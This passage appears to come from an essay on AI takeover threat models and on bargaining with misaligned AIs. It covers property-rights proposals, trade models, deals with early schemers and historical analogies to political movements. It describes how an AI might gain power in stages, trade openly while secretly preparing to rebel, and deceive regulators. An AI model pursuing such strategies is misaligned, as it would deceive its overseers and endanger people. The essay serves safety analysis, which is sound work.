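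The power that political movements gained from a first success also varied widely. A few cabinet posts gave the Nazis far more power than a share of government gave Sinn Féin. The Bolsheviks captured Petrograd in a night but had to fight a long civil war to keep power.

A partial success may still make a complete one possible. Money from a lawful business could pay for computing power, and a trusted adviser could recommend that the army buy AI-controlled weapons. The routes are then stages of one plan, or a combination in which each helps the next. Such an approach may be more dangerous than a hedge, but it is also easier to interrupt, because it can fail at any stage.

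### Giving an AI something to lose

If an AI would use force because it had nothing to lose, giving it something to lose might deter it. Salib and Goldstein start from the present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. The owner has reason to switch off a misaligned system, and the system has reason to prevent this, so each side does better by striking first. Threats of legal punishment add little deterrence, because the AI already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them.

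A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would be worthless, they argue, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach. But people and AIs could make many small trades, such as computing power for a new medicine, and both would gain from each one. War would end these gains and destroy resources. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more.

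The obvious objection is that an AI could use property it gained lawfully to buy computing power, weapons or political influence, then attack once it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but reply that an AI dangerous enough for rights to matter would otherwise attack almost at once, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They would also attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to disclose how they used their computing power, and the law could forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight or to spend money on weapons or political influence. An AI that broke these rules would pay according to how much the breach helped it gain power, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

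Their reply depends on the assumption that conflict is otherwise nearly certain. That assumption comes from a model in which the AI either cooperates or attacks. An AI with a multi-track strategy would profit from open trade while secretly preparing for war. The proposed duties are meant to prevent this, but they would work only if regulators could detect an AI that was trying to deceive them.

Other proposals differ on whether an AI should keep its property if it misbehaves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) favours letting AIs act through special legal entities. It accepts that these might give a treacherous AI resources, but argues that the AI would otherwise gather them less visibly, and that a court could confiscate the entity's assets or dissolve it. *Against Coercion* (2026) would instead give an AI inalienable ownership of its computing resources and of its weights, the numbers that make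 up a trained model. This would remove one reason to fight, but it would also guarantee by law that the AI kept these assets if it misbehaved, which the hedging argument only assumes. The proposal relies on other advanced AIs to stop any that turned against people, which would fail if the AIs cooperated with one another.

Trade also restrains an AI only while people have something to offer or some way to hurt it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows this with a model in which people and an AI divide one unit of resources. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose also that a fifth is enough to sustain the human labour and institutions on which the AI depends. The AI cares only about its own output, and without human help it can still produce a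 fraction θ of its maximum. It gains from a deal only if its share is larger than θ. A deal can therefore leave both sides better off only while

θ < 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Once the AI can achieve more than 80 per cent of its maximum output alone, it has no selfish reason to leave people a fifth of that output. People can then rely only on their ability to hurt the AI. If it needs no help at all, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes but does not prove that human leverage will shrink as AI becomes more capable. Salib and Goldstein expect useful trade to last longer than most people think, but they agree that trade would not restrain an AI that could win a war while losing almost nothing.

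AIs might still respect human property to protect their own. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if a group of AIs seized what people owned, each AI would have to worry that its own property would be seized next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody regards a farmer who takes eggs from a hen as a thief. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours, particularly if they had better ways to check whether another AI was trustworthy. Assadi's argument therefore depends on AIs seeing people as members of the same property system, and people without leverage could not ensure that.

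Some researchers propose narrower, earlier bargains. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs to help make later systems safe, while those AIs are still too weak to have a good chance of taking over. The main difficulty is trust. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, so an AI would have good reason to doubt an offer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests starting with deals that people can complete soon and the AI can verify.

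*Risk-Averse AIs* considers how much such a bargain would cost. An AI that valued every additional resource equally, and had an even chance of taking over the universe, would stay peaceful only if it were paid more than half the universe. Paying it that much could leave it well placed to seize the rest. The paper therefore recommends training AIs to prefer a modest certain gain to a large uncertain one. In its main example, such an AI has a 50 per cent chance of rebelling successfully and a 51 per cent chance of being paid as promised. An offer worth about $394 in total, or roughly ten cents a day, is enough to make it cooperate.

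Payments that small could hardly finance a takeover, which makes this a better answer to the financing objection than full property rights. But the calculation again assumes that an AI will either cooperate or rebel. An AI might take its ten cents and keep preparing to rebel, and it would lose the money only if it were caught. The arrangement also depends on the AI being as cautious as its developers intended, although it is meant for cases in which training has gone wrong. These bargains, like elections as a means of moderating a party, work best when the AI or party expects the other side to keep its promises and to be able to punish it for years to come.

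### What a few human movements can show

The cases show that a militia that can't defeat the state can still improve its party's terms, that a lawful council can protect preparations for an armed seizure of power, and that an army can destroy a party for something its members knew nothing about. Two or three good examples are enough to establish that each of these is possible. The cases also suggest questions to ask about an AI system, such as who benefits from ignoring its misconduct and whether its failures would be discovered together.

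The historical cases can't show how often a multi-track strategy succeeds, let alone how often it would succeed for an AI. This history covers fewer than ten movements in detail, and most are included because they won, lost spectacularly or left good records. Even a much larger sample would consist of people who could not copy themselves and whose governments could not retrain them. The ability to copy itself favours the AI, while the ability to retrain it favours its developer, and the historical record gives no way to weigh these differences against each other.

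The historical record is also weakest on the strategy that would matter most for AI, which is pursuing power lawfully while keeping an unlawful option secret. A movement that won this way without needing the unlawful option would look like an ordinary party, so historians may have missed examples. Researchers can look for a hidden option more easily in an AI system, because they can run the same model many times. They could give it tasks in which a permitted method and a forbidden one might both work, and see whether it prepares the forbidden method while using the permitted one.
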